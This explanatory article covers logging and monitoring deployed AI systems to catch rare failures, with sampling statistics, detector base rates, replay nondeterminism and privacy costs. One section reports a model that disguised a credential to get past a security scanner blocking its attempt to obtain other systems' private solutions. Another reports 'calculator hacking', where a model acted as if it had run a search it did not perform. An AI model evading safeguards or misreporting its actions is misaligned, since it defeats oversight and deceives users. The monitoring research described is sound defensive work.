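# Logging deployed AI systems to catch rare failures, and what it costs in privacy

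## What logs and metrics record, and what makes a failure rare

A company that runs an AI model for the public has to choose what to record about the model's behavior before it knows which failures it will want to find. Suppose a chat service handles ten million conversations a day and its model gives a dangerous answer in one out of a million, or about ten a day. The company may learn of one of them weeks later, from a complaint or a news report. If it still has the text of every conversation, its staff can read that one and search for others like it. If it stored only times and error codes, staff cannot tell the dangerous conversations from the rest, because the model answered promptly and nothing crashed.

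Testing before release usually can't rule out rare failures. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, say that typical test sets contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models receive billions a day. If a failure occurs once in a million conversations, a test of 1,000 has about a 0.1% chance of catching it. Much larger tests can also miss rare failures. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real conversations from an earlier OpenAI model and had a newer model write the next reply. They acknowledge that a simulation of 1 million conversations will probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million.

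A low overall failure rate can also arise in different ways. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt (the text that a user sends) can get a harmless answer one day and a harmful one the next. Jones and colleagues therefore measure a prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a fresh answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A rate of one in a million could mean that one prompt in a million fails every time, or that one prompt in a thousand fails one time in a thousand. An engineer who has stored a prompt that always fails can reproduce the failure at will. If the prompt fails one time in a thousand, even a thousand replays have only about a 63% chance of reproducing the failure, so the stored answer may be the only evidence that it happened.

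### The basic terms

Log, metric and trace are standard terms in software engineering, and their definitions here follow OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer*, a guide from an open-source project that standardises how programs record their own activity. For the chat service, the vocabulary looks like this:

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Timestamped messages that a service writes as it runs | "13:26:23, started request for the home page" |
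| Metric | A number that summarises many events over a period | The share of requests in the past hour that ended in an error |
| Trace | The linked records of all the steps that serve one request or complete one agent task | Question arrives, model calls a weather service, result returns, model answers |
| Full-content record | A stored copy of everything that went into and came out of one AI interaction, including tool calls | "Weather in Paris?", the call to the weather service, its result and the model's reply |
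| Metadata-only record | A stored entry about an interaction without its text | "14:02, model version 3, 100 tokens in, 180 tokens out, no error" |
| Aggregate monitoring | Watching totals, rates, clusters or summaries over many interactions | A weekly chart of how often the model refuses a request |
| Sampling | Keeping or reading only a chosen share of interactions | Staff read one conversation in every 10,000 |
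| Retention period | How long the operator stores a record before deleting it | 30 days |
| Zero data retention (ZDR) | An arrangement under which the provider does not store prompts and responses after answering, apart from stated exceptions | A bank's questions leave no stored text once the model has replied |

Tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes, and a tool call is a model's request to another program, such as a search engine.

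Defaults partly determine whether a log contains full content or only metadata. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a standard still in development, lists the fields to record for each call to a model. It requires the type of operation and the provider's name, along with the model's name, the error type and the conversation's identifier when they exist. It recommends token counts. The messages and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) are opt-in, and OpenTelemetry warns that the messages are likely to contain personal information. A developer who doesn't turn on the opt-in fields therefore records only metadata, in which a dangerous answer appears as a token count and a normal finish, as a harmless one would.

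The line between content and metadata is not always clear. In its guide to data controls for developers, OpenAI counts its classifiers' outputs as metadata, although a classifier has to process a prompt's content to label it. A stored label such as "probably about self-harm" reveals something about a user even if the operator kept none of the user's words.

According to the same guide, OpenAI keeps logs for detecting abuse of its API (the interface through which other companies' software calls its models) for up to 30 days by default. It keeps them longer if the law requires it, or if doing so is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people. Approved customers can choose zero data retention (ZDR), which keeps their prompts and responses out of those logs. Even under ZDR, OpenAI retains an image for manual review if a classifier detects possible child sexual abuse material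 in it, and some features still store data because they need it to work. OpenAI can also make particular models ineligible for ZDR for particular customers if it gives written notice, which is relevant to the 2026 dispute over mandatory retention.

### Four kinds of failure

Failures include misuse by users, such as extracting instructions for making a poison, and misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving a user about what it did. Jones and colleagues studied both, using queries that sought instructions for dangerous chemicals and tests of whether models would take power-seeking actions. Who is at fault matters less for the design of records than how much a reader has to see to recognise the failure.

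Anyone who reads the conversation containing the chat service's dangerous answer can see the failure, so the operator needs the full text and a way to pick that conversation out of ten million. The text has to include tool calls. Williams and colleagues know of only one significant new misbehaviour in traffic from OpenAI's ChatGPT across the releases they studied, which they call calculator hacking. The model used its web browser as a calculator and behaved as if it had run a search. Someone reading only the final answer could easily miss this, but the browser call reveals it. It is less clear whether the record also needs the model's written reasoning. In a test on public chat data, the team's estimates of misalignment rates were off by a factor of 2.5 on average when the automated grader could read the reasoning and 3.1 when it could not, a difference that was not statistically significant.

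A slight worsening spread over many conversations is harder to see in any single conversation. If an update raises the share of wrong drug doses from 2.0% to 2.3% of the answers that give one, a reader who finds a wrong dose can't tell whether the update caused it or the model would have made the mistake anyway. The operator needs to take the same measurement in the same way on a consistent sample every week, and it can delete most of the text once it has the scores. It also needs to know how much the rate varies when the model hasn't changed. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more within the life of one model than between that model and its successor, although changes to system prompts during those periods complicate the comparison. A rise of 0.3 points in the week of a release could easily be noise.

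Other harm is visible only when someone compares several sessions or accounts. In a hypothetical case, one account asks for a letter in the style of a bank, a second asks for a list of retirement homes in one town, and six weeks later a third asks for help with a telephone script that requests card numbers, saying it is for a security course. A reviewer who reads each conversation alone may well pass all three. To connect them, the operator needs identifiers that tie sessions to a person, device or payment method, and it must keep the records for longer than the gap between the requests. With a 30-day limit, it would delete the record of the letter before the request for the script arrived. The standard record also lacks a link between accounts, because OpenTelemetry's field list for a model call includes an identifier for the conversation but none for the user.

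Long agent tasks raise a related difficulty within a single session. An agent is a model that works through a task by itself in many steps, and its trajectory is the whole sequence of messages, tool calls and results. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an example from the company's internal trials. A model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. When a security scanner detected a credential and blocked the attempt, the model disguised the credential so that the scanner no longer recognised it. OpenAI comments that "each step can look acceptable on its own" while the trajectory leads to an outcome that nobody would approve.

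The example is imperfect because the model wrote openly, in its comments and reasoning, that it meant to get round the scanner, so a reviewer who read the right step would have noticed. But the reviewer would have had to find that step, and Williams and colleagues note that a typical agent trajectory can involve hundreds of tool calls. An operator that keeps a random 1% of individual model calls will have about two steps of a 200-step task, so operators that sample have to sample whole tasks. OpenAI responded by pausing the trial and building a monitor that follows the entire trajectory and can halt the session. When the company replayed a small set of earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and it judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. It published no counts, and it cautions that a replayed model does not always repeat the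 original action.

### Detection, estimation and investigation

An operator that suspects a failure may want to know whether it happens, how often, or why, and each question needs different data.

A failure is detected once a single instance reaches a person or program that recognises it. The searcher can therefore look wherever failures seem likely, as testers do in red teaming, where they deliberately search for inputs that make a model fail. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) points out that red teaming shows where and how a model fails but not how probable the failure is, because the testers have shifted the mix towards prompts that cause failures. A store that holds only the conversations flagged by a classifier has the same defect, since a hundred dangerous answers in it could be nearly all there were or a small part.

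Estimating a frequency requires a representative sample, a known total and a measurement that stays the same. Williams and colleagues sampled ChatGPT traffic uniformly and analysed about 1.3 million de-identified conversations from four releases. For new kinds of misbehaviour, they still set their detectable rate at about 0.003% of traffic, thirty times the one-in-a-million rate. Their sample also excluded temporary chats, ChatGPT Enterprise and API customers, and everyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data for model improvement, so the rates best describe the people who remained. For GPT-5.4, the team predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 conversations but measured 35.2 after release. They needed production records to discover this gap, and they attribute most of it to differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

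Statistical methods can stretch a small sample further. Jones and colleagues fit a curve to the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test set and extrapolate it. From 900 queries they predicted the risk among 90,000 to within a factor of ten in 86% of their misuse forecasts, on the assumption that the test queries resemble the later ones. Eshra and colleagues break a rare event into a chain of less rare ones. Their program starts with random prompts, keeps the fraction $p_0$ that produced the most extreme responses, generates variations on those, and repeats this until some responses pass a chosen threshold of severity. The estimate is

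$$\hat{p} = p_0^{\,m-1} \cdot \frac{n_F}{N},$$

where $m-1$ is the number of completed rounds and $n_F$ of the $N$ prompts in the last batch pass the threshold. If each round keeps a tenth, then five completed rounds and 10 successes in a last batch of 100 give one in a million, after about 600 model calls. Direct sampling would need a million calls to expect a single case.

The prompts in this method come from a mathematical construction rather than from users, and Eshra and colleagues tested for overlong and repetitive output. They describe their figures as reference measures, not estimates of prevalence in deployment. An operator still needs records of real use to measure how often these behaviours occur there.

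Investigating a cause requires fewer cases but far more information about each: the model version and settings, the system prompt, what every tool returned, and what the agent had permission to do. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies and found that logging systems commonly keep inputs, outputs and timings, while fewer keep reasoning or permissions. The links between agents are often missing too. If an agent deletes a customer database and the log doesn't include permissions, an investigator can establish that the agent did it and exactly when, but not whether anyone had authorised it. If the log doesn't include the agent's reasoning, the investigator can only reconstruct a plausible version from the inputs and outputs.

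All of this pushes an operator towards storing more content, which exposes more people. A service that stores everything to capture ten dangerous conversations a day also stores 9,999,990 others, including users' medical questions and family quarrels. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a study for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists the risk to privacy among the barriers to monitoring. It quotes the developers of Clio, a monitoring tool that reports patterns across many conversations, on the "privacy vs. granularity trade-off", in which an operator that can see failures in finer detail also sees more of its users.

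## How a record of an AI interaction differs from a web-service log

Companies have run large websites for decades from logs that contain very little of what their users read or write. A web server usually writes one line for each request it answers, such as this one:

`203.0.113.7 - - [07/Oct/2026:14:02:11 +0000] "POST /support/chat HTTP/1.1" 200 5123`

The line contains the user's network address, two dashes where login details could go, the time, the page the user sent data to, a status code (200 means success) and the number of bytes in the reply.

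Suppose that the page belongs to an online shop and that an AI agent answers there. A customer asks whether she can still return a coat she bought in August. The agent looks up the returns policy and her order, refunds £240 and tells her so. The shop accepts returns only within 30 days, so the refund is a mistake. A full-content record of the same request contains far more than the web server's line:

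| Field | Web-server log line | Full-content record of the agent's work |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked | 203.0.113.7 | The conversation's identifier, and the customer's account if the shop adds it |
| When | 14:02:11 | Start and end of each step |
| What the user sent | Something, to /support/chat | "Can I still return the coat I bought in August?" |
| Standing instructions | Nothing | The system prompt |
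| What produced the answer | Nothing | Model version, sampling settings, agent version |
| Material consulted | Nothing | The returns policy; the order, dated 12 August |
| Actions | Nothing | Call to the refund tool for order 8841, £240; result "refund issued" |
| Answer | 5,123 bytes | "Yes, I've refunded £240 to your card." |
| Status | 200 | No error, model finished normally |
| Automatic checks | Nothing | Harmful-content score of 0.01 |

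A well-run shop would have other records too, including an entry for the refund in its payments database. Its staff could learn from these that the refund happened, but they would need the agent's record to find out why.

### Failures that end in a success code

When a website fails, its software often produces an error signal. The server returns code 404 if a page doesn't exist and 500 if the program crashes, and a request times out if the database takes too long. An engineer can count these events without knowing what the users were doing.

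A wrong answer from a language model rarely produces such a signal. The model generates text for almost any input, and the software around it treats the request as a success once that text is delivered. Nothing in that process checks the text against the returns policy. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how to maintain agents, reports that whole tasks can fail in the same way. A coding agent can finish building a buggy program, and a diagnostic agent can stop before its analysis is detailed enough, with no sign of trouble during the run. The survey calls the usual method of searching logs for abnormal patterns "inherently inadequate" for failures specific to agents.

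The contrast with web services is only partial. Some agent failures cause ordinary errors. The survey's examples include malformed tool calls and agents that keep delegating a task to further agents until they reach a limit or time out. Websites also fail silently. A shop's site can apply a discount twice, or show yesterday's price because one server holds an old copy of the database, and still return a 200 (success) status each time.

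Once engineers know about a fault like the double discount, though, they can usually write an exact test for it. They could do the same for the mistaken refund by making the refund tool reject any order more than 30 days old. If the agent had only told the customer that she could return the coat, a person or another model would have to judge the answer, and either will sometimes judge wrongly.

### What an investigator needs from the record

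The shop now wants to know why the agent issued the refund. The investigator needs different parts of the record to test several possible explanations.

The developer may have written a system prompt that told the agent to be generous with regular customers. Without a record of that prompt, an investigator can't distinguish a model that ignored its instructions from one that followed bad ones. The investigator also needs the customer's messages, to see whether the customer asked an honest question or posed as a manager approving an exception. The system prompt is usually easier to keep, because thousands of conversations share it and it seldom contains anything about the user. An operator can store the text once and record only its name and version with each conversation.

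The returns policy may also have been out of date. If the agent's search found an old page with a 90-day limit, the model applied the text correctly. Under OpenTelemetry, the record should include at least an identifier and a relevance score for each retrieved document, but these may not be enough. If someone corrects the page the next morning, the identifier leads to the corrected text, and the investigator may conclude that the model misread it. To prevent this, the operator has to keep a copy of the retrieved text or identify its exact version.

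A change of model could also explain the mistaken refunds. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, the project's list of standard fields, has separate fields for the model the developer requested (such as "gpt-4") and the one that answered (such as "gpt-4-0613"). A provider can point a general name at a newer version, so a shop that kept only the requested name can't check whether the refunds began with an update. The shop also needs to record the sampling settings, which control how randomly the software chooses each token. Without them, an engineer who reruns the conversation may use different settings and misjudge how often the mistake occurs.

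The order system may instead have returned the wrong purchase date. Unless the record includes the tool's result, the investigator can't tell whether the model misread a correct date or relied on a wrong one. The arguments (the values the model passed to the tool) show which order it chose and how much it tried to refund. OpenTelemetry makes both arguments and results opt-in, so by default a trace can show that the refund tool ran without error but not the amount. Some commercial products record more. Snowflake's *Full-Stack Agent Tracing with Cortex AI Gateway* describes a service that also logs the identity behind each tool call and whether a policy blocked it.

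If the provider returns the model's written reasoning, the record might include a passage that cites the 30-day limit and then makes an exception to it. This is weaker evidence than a tool result, because written reasoning doesn't always match what determined the model's answer. OpenTelemetry has a field for the number of reasoning tokens, which measures the length of the reasoning but not its content.

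The shop may also want to know why its own checks did not stop the refund. If it kept no classifier scores, it can't tell whether the classifier missed the conversation or flagged it and nobody followed up. The record also has to identify the classifier and its scale because, as OpenTelemetry notes, a score of 1 could mean "relevant" in one evaluation system and "not relevant" in another.

Larger agents divide their work among sub-agents, so a mistake can also arise when one sub-agent passes information to another. One might read the policy and report that the shop "accepts returns", leaving out the time limit, and a second might issue the refund based on that summary. To find the mistake, an investigator needs identifiers that link the two sub-agents' records. Without them, both records look unremarkable, and the shop has no way to know that these two, among millions, belong together. Web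 companies developed traces to solve the same problem with requests that pass through dozens of separate services. OpenTelemetry's AI conventions reuse traces and add types of step for running a tool, an agent or a workflow.

### Replaying an interaction

Gaps in a record matter less when an engineer can rerun the interaction and watch what happens. This often works with a conventional program, because the same code usually gives the same result from the same input and data. A language model may respond differently even when it is given an exact copy of the original input.

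Some of the variation comes from deliberate randomness in how the software chooses each token, which engineers control with a setting called temperature. At temperature zero, the software always chooses the most likely token, so the same input should give the same text.

Rerunning a prompt often doesn't reproduce the original answer, even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, describes running the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting on Qwen3-235B, an openly available model. The runs, each 1,000 tokens long, produced 80 different answers. The most common one appeared 78 times, so an engineer who reran the prompt once would have had at best about an 8% chance of matching a particular stored answer word for word. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens.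 At the 103rd, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

The cause lies in how computers do arithmetic. They store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total:

$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0 \qquad\text{but}\qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

The order in which a computer adds numbers can change the result, because rounding wipes out a small number such as 0.1 when it is added to a huge one. A model's server performs many additions for each token and batches requests from several users. The low-level programs that do the arithmetic divide up the sums differently for different batch sizes, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. No text passes between users, but if two candidate tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference in rounding can change which one scores higher,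 and the model builds the rest of its answer on that choice.

Thinking Machines rewrote these low-level programs so that the order of the additions no longer depended on the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The change made the service slower. In a separate test with a smaller model on one graphics chip, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first deterministic version and 42 with an improved one. The company had not put much effort into optimising it, so the slowdown may shrink. An operator that runs its own models could adopt this approach, but it would also have to record the chip type and software version, since either can alter the rounding.

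A developer who reaches a model through a provider's API doesn't have that control. To repeat the original arithmetic, the developer would need to know the batch size at each step, and OpenTelemetry's list has no field for it. The list does include the seed, a number that makes the random choices start from the same point, but OpenTelemetry says only that requests with the same seed are "more likely to return same result". If the provider has retired the model, the developer can't rerun the request at all.

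Agents are even harder to replay. By the time the shop investigates, its order system lists the coat as refunded, so a new run would start from different facts. If the engineer left the real refund tool connected, the agent might also pay the customer twice. The engineer therefore has to disconnect the tools and supply their recorded results, which is possible only if the shop kept them. Even then, the model may make a call it did not make the first time, and the shop would have no recorded result for it.

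Replay is more useful for finding out what makes a failure likely. If 300 of 1,000 replays issue the refund, the engineer can delete the sentence about regular customers from the system prompt, run another 1,000 and see whether the number falls. Replay requires the full original input, and even with that input it can't establish which answer the customer received on 7 October.

### Current practice

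Most of what an investigator needs is the content of the interaction, which OpenTelemetry doesn't record by default. Privacy is one reason, but content is also often large, and recording it can cause problems with storage costs and regulation. It can also cause problems with access, because the people who maintain a service shouldn't necessarily be able to read what its users write.

Developers who opt in can put the text of an interaction directly into the trace. OpenTelemetry considers this best suited to cases such as systems still in testing, where there is little data and privacy rules either don't apply or are already met. For public services with large volumes or sensitive data, it recommends storing the text elsewhere and putting only a reference in the trace. An engineer could then see that a refund step took two seconds without being able to open the customer's messages, while a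 smaller group of investigators could read both the trace and the messages.

Commonly used logging software does not capture prompts and answers by default. Greptime (2026), a database company, shows how a developer can start recording calls to OpenAI's models with a single line of Python. Capturing the prompts and answers requires a separate setting.

According to TrueFoundry, an AI infrastructure company, OpenTelemetry has moved its AI conventions into a separate repository, which was still labelled "Development" and had no official release on 21 August 2026. The conventions change quickly. Datadog (2026), a monitoring company, reported that the May version added counts of reasoning tokens and required the tool's name in the title of each tool-call record. Datadog also described a new converter that translates records from two other vocabularies, OpenInference and OpenLLMetry, into OpenTelemetry's.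 A session at Observability Summit North America (2026) described adoption as "uneven".

Changes like these can also make monitoring fail without an error. Fngi (2026), in *Day 29｜展望*, part of a Chinese-language guide to monitoring agents, warns that if a software update renames a field, a dashboard that filters on the old name may silently lose some of its data. An operator tracking a rare failure on that dashboard could mistake the missing data for an improvement.

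Model providers have begun to support the conventions directly. *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026) reported that Anthropic started a public test in October 2026 of a feature that sends traces from its platform to a developer's own monitoring tools. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists the feature as available under ZDR and says that the receiving service's rules on retention and access apply to the data after delivery. A developer can therefore have a ZDR agreement with Anthropic and keep records of the same requests with another company.

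In *AgentTrace*, AlSayyad, Huang and Pal (2026) describe a tool that records much more. It wraps an agent's functions so that each call creates one entry when it starts and another when it finishes or fails. It separately saves the raw prompts and answers, along with any reasoning that the model's output marks off from the answer. It also logs the agent's interactions with outside systems, such as web requests and database queries. All the entries carry trace identifiers, so the shop could follow the refund from the model's reasoning to the payment request. But the entries for function calls contain only summaries of arguments and results, so an exact amount or date might still be missing. AlSayyad and colleagues say the overhead is minimal but report no measurements. They also don't test whether the records help anyone find a failure, or discuss how to protect the personal information in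 the prompts.

GitLab, a platform where programmers store and review code, takes nearly the opposite approach. Its developer guide, *LLM logging*, forbids logging user inputs, or complete prompts that contain user data, without explicit permission. Staff can turn on fuller logging for a particular user on GitLab.com, and organisations that run their own copy of the software can turn it on for the whole installation. Otherwise, the log keeps only the required fields. The rule works reasonably well for faults that recur, because staff can turn on fuller logging and wait for the next case. If a failure happens once in a million conversations, the next case will probably involve a different user, for whom fuller logging is off.

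### Differences of degree and of kind

Several differences between web logs and AI records are matters of degree. Agent traces have more steps than those of ordinary applications, and each step contains more data, according to Snowflake, which sells a service for storing them. But web companies already link and store large traces. A web service that spreads its work over many machines can also be nondeterministic, because the result can depend on which machine finishes first. Thinking Machines showed that engineers can remove the batch-size effect if they accept a slower service.

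Finding the cause of a failure works differently in an AI system than in a web service. The survey of agent maintenance describes traditional systems as largely deterministic and "specified by program logic". If a shop's website applies a discount twice, an engineer can usually trace the fault to particular lines of code, correct them and confirm that the same order now comes out right. An engineer can't trace the model's decision to refund the coat to a line of code, but can find out which instructions or documents make the refund more likely. This requires running the full input many times to measure how the refund rate changes.

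Web logs and AI records also expose users in different ways. A web log can leak secrets. For example, the address in a password-reset link often contains a code that lets anyone who has it set a new password, and the standard log line includes the address of every page a user opens. But the secret is in a known place, and the operator can delete it without losing anything an engineer needs to diagnose a slow page. Datadog reported that OpenTelemetry has accepted a proposal that would support this kind of cleaning by letting software redact fields that their designers have marked as sensitive.

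That method is much less useful for an AI record, because the private text is often the evidence. If the coat's buyer had explained that she was in hospital until late September, the shop could not find out whether this persuaded the agent to make an exception once it had redacted her message.

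## How many interactions must be examined to catch a rare failure

The chat service with ten million conversations a day and one dangerous answer per million produces about ten such answers daily. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, its operator must examine about three million conversations, whether it does this in a morning or over eight years. That figure and the others in the worked example depend on the following assumptions:

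| Input | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Interactions per day, $N$ | 10 million |
| Failure rate, $p$ | One in a million, so 10 failures a day on average |
| Pattern of failures | Each interaction fails or succeeds independently of the others |
| Sampling | Every interaction has the same chance, $s$, of selection |
| Readers | They recognise every failure they read |
| Detector | It flags 90% of failures and 0.1% of harmless interactions |
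| Complaints | Users complain about 1% of interactions, and each new failure adds one complaint |

### The chance of capturing at least one failure

A failure reaches a reader only if an interaction fails (probability $p$) and the operator selects it (probability $s$). Both happen with probability $ps$, so the chance that none of $N$ interactions delivers a failure is $(1-ps)^N$. The chance of capturing at least one is therefore

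$$1-(1-ps)^N \approx 1-e^{-Nps},$$

where $Nps$ is the average number of failures in the sample.

A 1% sample contains 0.1 failures a day on average, which gives a 9.5% chance of capturing at least one on a given day. For a 95% chance, the expected total in the sample has to reach 3, because $e^{-3}$ is about 0.05, and that takes 30 days.

| Share sampled | Read per day | Chance of a capture each day | Time to reach 95% |
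|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 0.1% | 8 years |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 1% | 300 days |
| 1% | 100,000 | 9.5% | 30 days |
| 10% | 1 million | 63% | 3 days |
| 100% | 10 million | 99.995% | 7 hours |

Every row comes to three million conversations. At a minute each, reading them would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work for one person.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, point out that a model with a million queries a day and a failure rate of one in a million produces one harmful output a day on average. Some days will have two or three and others none, so the chance of at least one on a given day is 63%. Multiplying the failure rate by the number of queries gives the average number of failures, which approximates the chance of seeing at least one well only when it is far below 1.

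Real failures also tend to cluster. If a faulty update caused 300 failures on one day and none for the rest of the month, a 1% sample would have a 95% chance of capturing at least one that day and no chance on the others. Clustering matters more if the operator samples users instead of conversations. If one user accounts for all ten of a day's failures, a 1% sample of users has a 1% chance of capturing any of them, compared with 9.6% for a 1% sample of conversations.

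Readers also miss some failures. If they recognise only half of those they see, the operator must examine six million conversations instead of three million.

### The rule of three

Suppose that readers examine $n$ conversations and find no failures. The true rate could still be above zero, and the operator can calculate how high it could plausibly be. The largest rate that would still produce a clean sample 5% of the time satisfies $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, which gives

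$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

This is the rule of three: no failures in $n$ interactions leaves a 95% upper bound of about $3/n$ on the failure rate.

Researchers in drug safety use the rule when a trial finds no cases of a suspected side effect. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the medical literature first discussed the rule in 1975. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of a painkiller, used it to plan for 1,250 patients. If none of them had liver problems, the researchers could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 2.4 per 1,000.

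If readers check 100,000 of the chat service's conversations in a day and find no dangerous answers, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 100,000. The service could be producing 300 dangerous answers a day, thirty times the assumed number, and the readers would still have a 5% chance of seeing none. Thirty such days in a row lower the bound to one in a million. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* notes that the same derivation works for other confidence levels. For 99% confidence, the operator has to replace the 3 with 4.6.

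The bound of 3 in 100,000 equals the 0.003% that Williams and colleagues set as their detectable rate for new misbehaviour in ChatGPT. Their audit of real conversations with GPT-5.4 found no new type, consistent with their prediction that none would occur at or above that rate. But an audit can miss failures that are in its sample. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads "no serious adverse effects were seen" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. Williams and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit, since their evidence that the audit can spot new misbehaviour comes from one relatively common case, the calculator hacking that began with GPT-5.1. If an audit would recognise only half of the failures in its sample, the bound doubles to $6/n$.

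The rule gives an upper limit, which can mislead when treated as an estimate. Drug regulators have companies use the rule to assign a frequency to side effects that appear only after a drug goes on sale. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings* warns that this can make some side effects look more common than they are, because a small trial produces a high limit even when the true rate is tiny.

To show with 95% confidence that a model succeeds at least 99.999% of the time, direct testing requires about 300,000 runs without a failure. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) say in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that tight bounds on such rare failures require a prohibitive number of model runs.

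A single failure gives only a rough estimate of the failure rate. If readers find one failure in three million conversations, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about one in 120 million to one in 540,000, a 220-fold range.

### Storing a failure and detecting it

An operator that keeps every conversation has stored all ten of the day's dangerous answers, but it still has to find them among ten million. It can't pay people to read everything, so it needs a program to choose what they read.

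The assumed detector flags nine of the ten failures. It also flags 0.1% of the 9,999,990 harmless conversations, or about 10,000. If $d$ is the detector's sensitivity (the share of failures it flags) and $f$ its false-positive rate, the probability that an alert is genuine is

$$\frac{pd}{pd+(1-p)f} = \frac{9}{10{,}009} \approx 0.09\%.$$

Reviewers who spent a minute on each alert would need about 167 hours a day, which is the work of 21 people. They would find one failure in every 1,100 alerts.

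People who judge the detector by its 90% and 0.1% figures tend to expect much better because they overlook how rare the failures are, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. UT Austin's *Intrusion Detection*, a lecture on spotting attacks on computer networks, gives a milder example. If 1% of connections are attacks and a detector classifies both attacks and normal connections correctly 90% of the time, about 92% of its alerts are false. Failures in the chat service are 10,000 times rarer than those attacks.

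In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) argued that the false-alarm rate therefore limits intrusion detection systems more than their ability to recognise attacks does. The same holds for the chat service, where raising the detector's sensitivity from 90% to 100% would find one more failure a day, while halving its false-positive rate would remove 5,000 false alerts a day. For half of the alerts to be genuine, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.9 in a million, less than a thousandth of the assumed rate. Axelsson warned in a later journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, that the required rate may be unattainable in some cases.

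The detector still helps a great deal. The 10,009 alerts contain nine failures, whereas the same number of random conversations would contain 0.01 on average. Reviewers who read only 100 randomly chosen alerts a day would have an 8.6% chance of finding a failure, nearly the same as if they read 100,000 random conversations. But someone reading random conversations might notice a kind of failure that nobody designed the detector to recognise.

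### A second detector

The operator could pass all the alerts to a second detector of the same quality and show reviewers only what both detectors flag. If the two make their errors independently, the second keeps about eight of the nine true alerts (90%) and 10 of the 10,000 false ones (0.1%). Reviewers then have about 18 alerts a day, and nearly half are true. Because the second detector processes only a thousandth of the traffic, it can be slow and expensive to run.

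This result holds only if the two detectors make their errors independently. The second detector's 0.1% false-positive rate applies to harmless conversations in general, but the 10,000 harmless conversations that reach it have already been flagged by the first. They might include a novelist working out how a character poisons her husband, or a nurse asking about lethal doses. If the second detector was trained on similar examples, it will probably flag many of them too.

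| Share of the first detector's false alerts that the second also flags | False alerts left per day | Share of remaining alerts that are genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent errors) | 10 | 45% |
| 1% | 100 | 7% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 0.8% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 0.2% |

In the extreme case, the second detector is a copy of the first and flags the same conversations, so reviewers still get nine true alerts and 10,000 false ones.

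An operator can learn which row applies by running the second detector on the first detector's false alerts instead of on a general set of harmless conversations. The operator can also make shared mistakes less likely by giving the second detector different information, which in the novelist's case could be the earlier messages where she described her plot. Providers face the same problem when they use a classifier that needs little compute to decide what to send to one that needs more.

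Overlap between the two detectors does less harm to the detection of genuine failures. If the second detector recognises exactly the failures that the first did, it flags all nine instead of eight. Either way, the system misses the tenth failure because the second detector never receives it. To have a chance of catching it, the operator would have to run both detectors on all the traffic and accept an alert from either. With independent errors, that would catch 9.9 failures a day on average but produce about 20,000 false alerts.

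### When totals fail and when they win

The operator would not notice the dangerous answers by charting the number of complaints instead of reading conversations. At a complaint rate of 1%, users make about 100,000 complaints a day, and chance alone moves that total up or down by about 315 (one standard deviation). If the dangerous answers begin after an update and each one leads to a complaint, the daily total rises by only ten.

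A power calculation gives the number of interactions needed to detect such a change reliably. Suppose that the operator knows the normal complaint rate, $p_0$, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise of size $\delta$. It uses a two-sided test at the 5% level, meaning that it accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. It then needs approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,p_0(1-p_0)}{\delta^2}$$

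interactions, where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. For a rise of one in a million on a baseline of 1%, this gives about 78 billion, or 21 years of traffic. Over those 21 years, the normal complaint rate would have to stay constant to within much less than 0.0001 percentage points, which is hardly possible for any real service.

The same method works well for a larger change. If an update raises the complaint rate from 1.0% to 1.1%, the operator needs about 78,000 interactions, which arrive in 11 minutes. (The figure is about 80,000 after allowing for the slightly greater variation at the higher rate.) This rise is 1,000 times larger, and the formula squares $\delta$, so the operator needs a millionth of the data. As with the wrong drug doses, reading individual conversations would be a poor way to find this change.

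Someone who reads conversations and recognises failures on sight needs ten times as many conversations to catch a failure that is ten times rarer. Someone who has only a total that mixes the failure with other events needs a hundred times as many interactions. For a one-in-a-million failure, the first method takes three million conversations and the second takes 78 billion interactions.

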